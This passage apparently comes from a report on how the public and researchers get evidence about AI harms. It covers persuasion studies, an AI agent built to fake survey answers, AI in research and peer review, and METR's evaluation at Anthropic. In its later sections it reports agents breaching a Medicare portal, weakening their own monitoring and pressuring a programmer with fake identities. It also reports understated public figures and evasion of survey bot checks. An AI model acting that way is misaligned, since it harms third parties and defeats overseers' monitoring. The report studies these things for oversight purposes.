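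Researchers have also tested whether models favour their own makers without any obvious instruction to do so. Esben Kran and colleagues included "brand bias" in DarkBench, a 2025 set of 660 test prompts, and found that some models favoured their developers' products. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Steven Lehr and colleagues ran about 20,000 queries on four widely used models. In word-association tasks, the models overwhelmingly matched positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives, and negative words with those of competitors.

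The preference disappeared when Lehr's team used the same models through the programming interface, as most testers do, because the models often could not identify themselves there. When the team told a model its name, the preference returned, and when they told it that it was a rival, it favoured the rival. This suggests that the company probably did not deliberately train the model to be loyal. Testers who use the programming interface could also miss a slant that ordinary users encounter every day.

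The preference extended beyond word games to how the models rated job candidates and medical chatbots. But neither team asked about lawsuits against the developers or the risks of AI, which a worried parent or voter would want to know about. Answers about a single company are fairly easy to check, since anyone can put the same question to a rival's assistant, and Google has no reason to protect OpenAI. Comparing rivals works less well for the risks of AI in general, because all the assistants might share the same slant. It isn't obvious which way that slant would go. Developers gain if the public is calm about AI, but some, including Anthropic, often warn about its dangers, and their assistants could just as well overstate the risks.

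### Persuasion and accuracy

Two large studies published in December 2025 found that conversation with a chatbot can change people's minds, which means slanted answers can do more damage. In one of them, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the individual made less difference.

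The most persuasive instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Hackenburg's team checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Instructing GPT-4o to concentrate on information lowered the accurate share of its claims from 78 to 62 per cent. A likely reason is that a model pressed for more and more facts runs out of well-established ones. A developer or campaign that trained a model only to persuade could therefore make it less truthful without intending to, though the finding does not show that false claims persuade better than true ones.

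In the other study, published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of video advertisements tested in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

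*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that, across more than 16,000 conversations, newer AI models changed political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did, including professional canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI had sizeable effects on behaviour as well as opinion.

The people in these experiments had agreed to hold a conversation. A campaign has to find voters willing to talk to its chatbot, and most will ignore it. The company behind a popular assistant doesn't have this problem, because people already come to the assistant with questions.

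### The case that AI improves public knowledge

The same ability can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue against it. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

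The philosopher Dan Williams argues that assistants will improve public knowledge more broadly. Social media gave an audience to people whom editors and experts used to keep out, whereas he expects AI to spread expert opinion by explaining it patiently and clearly to everyone. Companies have a commercial reason to make assistants accurate, since customers who use them at work need correct answers. Grok offers some evidence for his view. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and Rand studied about 1.7 million requests to check posts on X and found that Grok, despite its owner's politics, rated posts by Republicans as inaccurate more often than posts by Democrats. Professional fact-checkers show the same pattern.

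Assistants could be most useful where the press is weak. The Reuters Institute found that about a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge how reliable a source is, and that this use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free. An American assistant is independent of those governments, much as the air-quality monitor at the US embassy in Beijing was independent of China's official monitors.

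Relaying expert opinion would do more to correct a diffuse harm if the experts had already recognised it. In 1960 most American smokers had heard that scientists disagreed about the danger, and an assistant that reported the conclusions of the main health bodies could have saved lives. An assistant asked about leaded petrol that year would probably have repeated Kehoe's view that lead in the body was natural, because most specialists believed it. Clair Patterson, who challenged that view, would have looked like a geologist with an odd theory. Assistants that follow expert opinion should therefore speed up public acceptance of a harm once scientists agree on it, but they could make it harder for the first person who notices it to get a hearing.

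The results of the experiments on conspiracy theories also depended on the researchers' instructions to the model. In a 2026 follow-up with about 2,700 Americans, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory, and it was about as good at raising belief as at lowering it. An instruction to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories, which gave the truth an advantage. For most assistants, only the developer can impose that requirement on every conversation.

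AI also helps reporters investigate. In 2024 the *New York Times* obtained more than 400 hours of recorded meetings of an American group that campaigned on claims of election fraud. Its reporters used AI to transcribe the recordings, which came to about five million words, and to pick out passages worth reading. No newsroom could easily have spared the staff to listen to it all. Newsrooms would have similar trouble reading all the internal documents that lawsuits force AI developers to release.

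*FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of about 200 works on AI in journalism, describes editorial judgement shifting in small steps from journalists to the models they work with, and from newsrooms to the companies that supply those models. In a 2024 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the media scholar Mike Ananny argues that a free press must understand its tools well enough to find and correct its own mistakes, which is difficult when a private company keeps their workings secret. The *Times* reporters could check any passage the software found against the original recording, but they had no such check for passages it missed. A reporter who uses OpenAI's model to search OpenAI's documents would have the same problem.

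## AI in surveys and scientific research

Some diffuse harms leave little evidence outside surveys. Loneliness doesn't appear on death certificates, for example, so researchers have to ask people about it. Behavioural researchers now mostly find those people through online platforms, which pay members of the public small sums to answer questions. Researchers who run a survey online see only the respondents' answers, so they have no source to go back to, whereas reporters who search recordings with AI can still listen to the recordings.

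### An AI agent that takes surveys

Survey researchers have usually assumed that coherent answers come from a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested this assumption by building an autonomous AI agent that fills in surveys. The agent reads each question and passes it to a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which has a made-up identity, including an age, income, education and home state, and a record of its earlier answers. The agent then waits about as long as such a person would need to read the question, moves the mouse and types the answer one key at a time, with typos.

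Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, gave the agent 20 standard questions for catching bots and careless people. He ran each one 300 times, and the agent failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time. Some researchers set tasks that are easy for AI but too hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent declined these nearly 98 per cent of the time.

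A few fake answers can change the result of a close poll. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead amounts to 16 people, so 17 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it. Westwood did this calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign and found that 10 to 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. Each would have cost five cents, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). Polls can later be checked against the election result, but a survey of loneliness has no comparable result to check it against.

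Fake answers could also distort a survey without anyone intending it. In one test, Westwood gave his agent a psychological scale that measures people's wish to see society thrown into chaos. The agent never agreed with two of the statements, whatever identity he gave it, probably because the model's developer had trained it to avoid such opinions. If many respondents used the same model, a survey would underestimate extremism. Collecting more answers would not fix this, because the errors would be correlated, like those of the laboratories that all used reagents containing lead.

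### How many respondents are AI

Westwood showed what an agent can do, but not how many agents are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a single survey is much easier than staying undetected on a well-run platform, which tracks each member's devices and behaviour over many surveys. They also complain that he withheld his code, so nobody can repeat the test.

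Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 11 to 16 per cent of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and at most 1 per cent on each of the other platforms. The flagged respondents behaved more like older scripted bots than like language models. Differences between platforms in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than the flagged respondents did.

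Prolific, a company that sells access to survey respondents, paid for this study and employs its lead author. It would lose customers if researchers stopped trusting online surveys. Its detector made no mistakes in a trial on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, but Westwood pointed out in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that outside researchers can't test it. The low figures may well be right, but they measure the quality of Prolific's own product, and readers have to trust the company that the detector works.

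Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found far more suspected AI respondents. Between 6 and 41 per cent of participants failed their tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4 per cent of people they tested in person. The two teams used different tests, so the difference between their results may partly reflect what each test counts as AI. They agree that the problem varies greatly between platforms and is fairly small on some.

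Respondents who use a chatbot to help with their answers are probably more common than AI agents. Westwood cites a 2024 sample in which 34 per cent of Prolific respondents said they had used AI on open-ended questions. Human fraud is an old problem. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes people who trade worker accounts on Facebook and take surveys meant for residents of other countries.

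### Catching the agents

Researchers have begun adding checks to surveys to detect AI agents. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, sent nine kinds of agent through a survey 40 times each. Every kind failed at least one check, but no single check caught all nine. OpenAI's agent was detected because it pasted text into the answer boxes. Agents built from free software never pasted, but on every run they followed an instruction hidden from human view in the web page. These agents cost nothing to run except electricity, so fraud can be profitable even when a survey pays very little.

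The agents differed from humans much more in their written answers than in their timing or multiple-choice answers. But comparing groups of answers is easier than judging one respondent. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors of AI text did little better than chance when an agent imitated a complete person. Combining several clues from the respondent's behaviour worked better.

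Simple measures still stop many careless cheats. According to *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), tracking copying and pasting detects AI use fairly reliably, and many agents disclosed that they were AI and refused to answer surveys not meant for them. But someone who wants to corrupt a survey can easily prevent such disclosures and refusals by instructing the agent to pass as human, as Westwood's agent was instructed to do.

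A stronger defence is to establish who the respondents are before surveying them. The survey company Verasight, which has a commercial interest in the matter, recommends checking identities against voter files and phone records in *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025). Westwood thinks surveys that draw people from lists of postal addresses are probably immune. The US government's survey of high-school students, the source of the figures on girls' sadness, is done in classrooms, where an agent can't easily take part. AI therefore mainly threatens cheap surveys that anyone can join, and researchers can avoid the problem if they have funding for better ones.

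### Papers written with AI

AI has spread much further in the writing of scientific papers. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated its use from ordinary words that chatbots produce unusually often, such as "these" and "potential". From the trend between 2018 and 2022, they calculated that 67 per cent of biomedical abstracts in December 2025 should have lacked "these", but only 50 per cent did. Even if AI had put the word into every abstract it was used on, it must have been used on about a quarter of all abstracts to cause a fall that large.

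Many abstracts written with AI don't contain "these", so the true share is at least a quarter. Using many marker words, the team estimated that researchers had used AI for 68 per cent of abstracts and 89 per cent of full papers by the end of 2025. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) reports a lower but still large share in another field.

These estimates count light editing as well as whole paragraphs written by AI, and a paper polished by a chatbot can be sound. Scientists in countries where most people don't speak English as a first language used AI about twice as often as those in English-speaking countries, which suggests that many wanted help with the language. Within papers, AI had helped with about 32 per cent of passages describing methods and 68 per cent of passages in the discussion, where scientists explain what their results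 mean. Researchers can't tell from word counts whether the AI changed the explanation or only the wording.

Holzwarth and colleagues could make their estimate only because they had text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Almost nobody wrote papers with a chatbot before then, so older text is a clean baseline, as old snow was for Patterson's measurements of lead. But language changes even without AI, so the team had to extend the old trend to guess how people would have written in 2025 without it. Such guesses get less reliable every year, because some people pick up chatbots' habits and others avoid words that have become notorious, such as "delves". In the study of astronomy papers, the excess of marker words is already fading. Anyone who studies public mood through online posts faces the same difficulty, since chatbots now write some of the posts.

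Chatbots sometimes cite papers that don't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) compared the number of references that match no known work with the number expected from earlier years, and estimated that four large collections of papers would contain 146,932 invented citations from 2025 alone. These were spread thinly across many papers, so excluding a handful of dishonest authors would not remove them. A reader can detect an invented citation by looking it up, but a plausible misreading of a real paper is much harder to catch.

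### Peer review and the video rule at STOC

AI also increases the number of papers that need checking. In September 2026, scientists submitted 40,363 papers to arXiv, the main website for sharing papers in physics, mathematics and computer science before publication. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, calculated that submissions outside computer science had been 17 per cent above their earlier trend since December 2025. Mathematics submissions doubled in a year. The rise followed the release of AI agents that can work unaided for long periods, and it was strongest in fields that depend more on reasoning and writing than on experiments. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, but no other explanation fits the pattern as well. From October, arXiv limited each person to two new papers a month.

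Contaldi directed an AI agent that collected the data, analysed them and wrote the first draft. His paper therefore also shows how AI can help observers, by quickly doing work that a busy physicist might never have found time for. Other researchers can repeat the calculation because the monthly counts are public.

Journals and conferences rely on peer reviewers, experts who judge a paper before publication, and some reviewers now leave the job to AI. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the accuracy of the software. If a paper's authors and reviewers rely on the same model, it may miss a mistake in the paper that it made itself.

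Few publishers still try to keep AI out of papers. The journal *Science* banned AI-generated text in January 2023 but began allowing disclosed use that November. FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing, banned it for 2026 but will accept disclosed use in 2027 (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). Human authors remain responsible for everything in their papers.

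STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is because AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. The committee feared a flood of submissions, more mediocre papers, and talks by people who could not answer basic questions about their own work. It had reason to fear a flood, since ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before.

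Every STOC submission must include a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible human author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Authors may submit at most five papers, under their own names, and the conference publishes them all. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. STOC still received 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

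A good talk shows that at least one person understands the argument and so might notice a mistake in it, though it doesn't show that the theorem is true. The rule also disadvantages people who are nervous on camera or speak poor English, some of whom gain the most from AI's help with writing.

### Who pays for research on AI

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argued that technology companies, like the tobacco industry, had used research money to look responsible, influence universities, steer scientists' questions and find sympathetic academics. They then checked whether computer scientists working on AI at four leading North American universities had received funding from large technology companies. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received some. Of 33 who worked on the ethics of AI, 32 had some financial tie to these companies,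 counting past jobs and internships.

The comparison with tobacco is unfair in one respect. Most of this money pays for building AI, which has many uses, and working at Google is a normal way for a computer scientist to learn the trade, whereas few doctors needed to work at Philip Morris to learn theirs. But independence is harder to keep when the companies employ so many of the people who understand the technology. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004.

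Nobody has yet counted the industry ties in research on AI's harms as carefully as Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted those in research on social media. In the dispute over survey agents, for example, Gordon and Rothschild disclosed in their reply to Westwood that Gordon works for Prolific and Rothschild used to advise it. Readers can use this disclosure to discount the study, but it doesn't give them an independent estimate to use instead.

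### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can check an AI's work without trusting the AI or its maker. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two relied on that paper.

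About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, but the three withdrawn papers did not, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. A small program at the centre of Lean checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on whether a professor, a student or an AI wrote the proof, or on how fluent the writing is. Anyone can repeat the check on another computer.

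Mathematicians had trouble knowing which results to trust long before AI. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) explains that no one can personally check every result they build on, so mathematicians tend to rely on colleagues they know and journals they respect. If a computer has checked the proof, they can also use a stranger's theorem. Lean, a program that does this checking, began at Microsoft in 2013, so a tool can be independent even if a technology company paid for its invention, provided everyone can inspect and run it.

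People still have to check that the code states the right theorem. Xena gives the example of a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a version that doesn't exclude zero is false. That mistake is easy to spot in two lines, but some modern theorems need thousands of lines just to state. For about 38 of roughly 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said it did.

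The checker, Lean, has other limits. It has had a bug that could let a false proof through, though programmers can find and repair such bugs in public. Checking large proofs also takes powerful computers. The mathematician who writes the Xena blog tried to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him a more powerful one. A valid proof also doesn't show whether its maker properly credited other people. In August 2026, mathematicians accused OpenAI of breaking academic norms in earlier work, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026).

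A mathematician who has read the statement of a theorem can leave checking the proof to the program Lean, but no program can check in this way whether companion chatbots make teenagers lonelier. A computer can rerun a study's analysis and confirm that the published figure follows from the data. But it can't tell from the data alone whether teenagers or AI agents filled in the survey, whether the questions measured loneliness, or how the same teenagers would have felt without the chatbot. Most of the difficulty in research on social harms lies in establishing what the data mean and where they came from.

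## What outsiders can see of AI developers' systems

Some possible harms of AI appear first in records that only its developers hold. If an AI agent working inside OpenAI ignores an instruction, the evidence is a log on OpenAI's computers. If AI models speed up the research that produces the next models, the evidence is in the developer's test scores and training records. Faster research could be harmful if safety testing and lawmaking don't speed up with it. Outsiders can't collect either kind of evidence themselves, whereas the US embassy could measure Beijing's air pollution from its own roof.

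### Who can examine the systems

Academics can test ChatGPT or Claude as ordinary customers, which is enough to measure traits such as flattery. But developers can close their accounts, and in March 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking developers not to ban people who test for safety problems in good faith. Nobody needs permission to study a model that its developer has released for download, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release their most capable models this way. Neither method gives academics access to a model that a developer uses only internally.

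Government institutes see more. The UK's AI Security Institute tests some models before their release, under voluntary agreements with the developers.

Private evaluators also work by agreement with developers, on terms that vary. The best known is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. When it assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and had ten business days to test the model itself. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, though METR approved the final version.

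In October, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

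Anthropic compared METR's access to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. But the law requires banks to admit examiners, whereas Anthropic chose to admit METR. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. That protects METR's judgement, but METR's access is still what Michael Wagner, writing about Meta's election studies, called "independence by permission".

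Leakers don't need the developer's permission, but they can lose a lot. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without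 that conflict reviewed their work.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected. The company could still refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models or get the chance to use them.

The main published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that this number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure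 near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

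Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, calculates how much more research labour a doubling would require in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour. In a simple model that gives them equal weight, the labour needed rises with the square of the speed-up, so finding methods two to three times as fast through labour alone takes four to nine times as much of it. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at a faster pace, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

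Anyone can check Cotra's arithmetic, but not most of the evidence for the doubling it starts from. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators say Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence they found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a list of the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, which included forecasts for future models. Cotra, who saw only the public version, notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration are also missing.

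Anthropic said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because publishing the evidence could have sped up AI development across the industry. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced what it removed.

The removals don't seem to have hidden an unwelcome conclusion, since METR's published estimate was higher than anything Anthropic had said publicly. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and investors may like to read that its research has doubled in speed. Two other details are more worrying. Midway through the project, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR also acknowledged that it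 might lose access to companies in future if it criticised the removals.

Another evaluator could not repeat METR's work from the published assessment. Any laboratory clean enough could repeat Patterson's measurements of lead, and some did.

### What Anthropic told the public and its investors

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI accelerates research. The company reaches that threshold if it observes or expects two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in a single year, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

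METR had also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in it was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and concluded that the public version had understated the acceleration.

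"Less than two" was true of 1.97, but a reader could easily have imagined 1.3. None of METR's methods can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that they had not.

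Anthropic was more forthcoming with investors. On 26 October it filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. In it, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

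Investors can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out an important risk. Fear of lawsuits may not explain the whole difference between the two documents, because the evidence had also grown since August. Still, the public learned about the threshold through a law written to protect shareholders.

METR's review came out 16 weeks after the date it covered. If research has doubled in speed, developers can now make as much progress in 16 weeks as they used to make in 32, so the same delay leaves outside observers further behind.

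### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune. In June, one of the agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

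A delay like this can happen because a developer is slow to notice what its agents have done or slow to tell the victim. Better monitoring would help with slow detection, and a legal deadline would help with slow reporting. But a deadline that starts only when the developer discovers an incident gives it no reason to monitor its agents more closely.

The 19 cases also don't show how often agents misbehave. OpenAI could publish only the cases it had detected, and outsiders can't calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks its agents carried out. A developer that searches its logs carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and may get worse publicity for it. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its cases, though the Medicare breach would have been hard to keep secret once the Australian government knew.

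Bot Mutiny describes Anthropic's disclosure that, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

When an AI agent breaks into someone else's computer, the computer's owner may have logs that the developer doesn't control. Misbehaviour inside the developer's own systems leaves no outside record. OpenAI said in October that its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work in two recent cases, ABC News reported.

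### AI that monitors AI

Agents produce far more work than people can read, so developers increasingly use other AI models to watch them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the company's research. Zinner describes Anthropic's plan, which it calls "eyes on everything", to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems.

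How well one AI model can monitor another depends partly on which model is the monitor. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model reviewed an agent's actions and tried to tell whether it was pursuing a second task alongside its assigned one. The monitor's accuracy depended on how capable it was compared with the agent. This makes it harder to monitor a developer's strongest new model, because the developer has no stronger one to use as the monitor. If the monitor and the agent are versions of the same model, they may also share blind spots.

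Outsiders can test a monitor by trying to get misbehaviour past it and counting what it misses. Bot Mutiny reports that the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, which required OpenAI's permission. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

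Another kind of monitor uses tools that describe the activity inside a model in words, and could reveal things that the model's answers do not. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors the company already runs on live systems, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Outsiders can't run these tools on Claude by themselves, because the tools require access to the model's internal workings.

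People still have to act on what a monitor flags. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a company's human reviewers can be reviewers in name only, without the time, evidence or authority to intervene.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest law in force. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure, to the European Commission without undue delay. A voluntary code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives developers 2 to 15 days to report after they learn of their model's involvement, depending on the harm. The code also commits signatories to using outside evaluators in most cases, though the Act does not require an independent audit. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine developers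 up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. EU law also protects people who learn of violations of the Act through their work and report them.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They don't have to hire an auditor. The law protects employees who work on such risks if they warn the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic danger, but not if they leak to the press.

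SB 53 defines critical incidents and catastrophic risks narrowly. Most of its categories of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so the Medicare breach would probably not have counted if it had happened in California. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that made ten million people slightly lonelier would not meet this definition.

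The United States has no comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies with the legal status of bank examiners, which METR lacks. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

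The laws in force only partly force disclosure. The European Commission can obtain evidence that a developer would prefer to withhold, but it must protect trade secrets. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries. Governments will therefore learn more than the public. That may be enough if they act on what they learn, which British governments were slow to do with smoking.

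Congress could force more disclosure without passing a new law. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that it subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that legislators should want to see METR's full report. A committee could read the missing evidence in private, which would largely address Anthropic's concern that disclosure would help other developers. It could also publish some of the evidence, as Henry Waxman did with tobacco company papers in 1995.

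## What the cases share and where AI differs

Societies have found several ways to get evidence that a company controls, and a congressional subpoena would be another. The times in this table run from the first strong public warning to the first large measure or, for tobacco, to the start of a lasting fall in sales.

| Case | Who controlled data and instruments | Who controlled the press | What broke the control | Time taken |
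|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Mostly public bodies; makers paid for some research | Independent owners; makers bought advertisements | The ozone record at Halley, later aircraft measurements | 13 years (1974–87), with partial bans after 4 |
| Leaded petrol | The industry, which funded nearly all American research | Independent owners | Patterson's clean laboratory and his other funders | 48 years (1925–73) |
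| Tobacco | Public bodies and charities; makers funded rival research | Independent owners, many of whom sold cigarette advertising | Death records and official reports, later the industry's own files | 24 years (1950–74) |
| Air in Chinese cities | City and national governments | The government, through censorship | The US embassy's monitor, later automatic stations | 5 years (2008–13) |
| Social media | The platforms, for most data | Independent owners, but platforms rank what users see | Leaks, lawsuits and national surveys | 4 years (2021–25), though scientists dispute the harm |
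| AI chatbots | Developers, though users keep their own transcripts | Independent owners, but assistants relay some news | Transcripts, press reports and lawsuits | 1 year (2024–25), for the most visible harms only |

These times depend heavily on the starting date. Correcting leaded petrol took 48 years from Yandell Henderson's warning but only eight from Clair Patterson's 1965 estimate, so most of the delay came before anyone had a clean measurement. With tobacco, the delay came after good evidence was available in 1950, and American cigarette sales per person stayed high until 1974.

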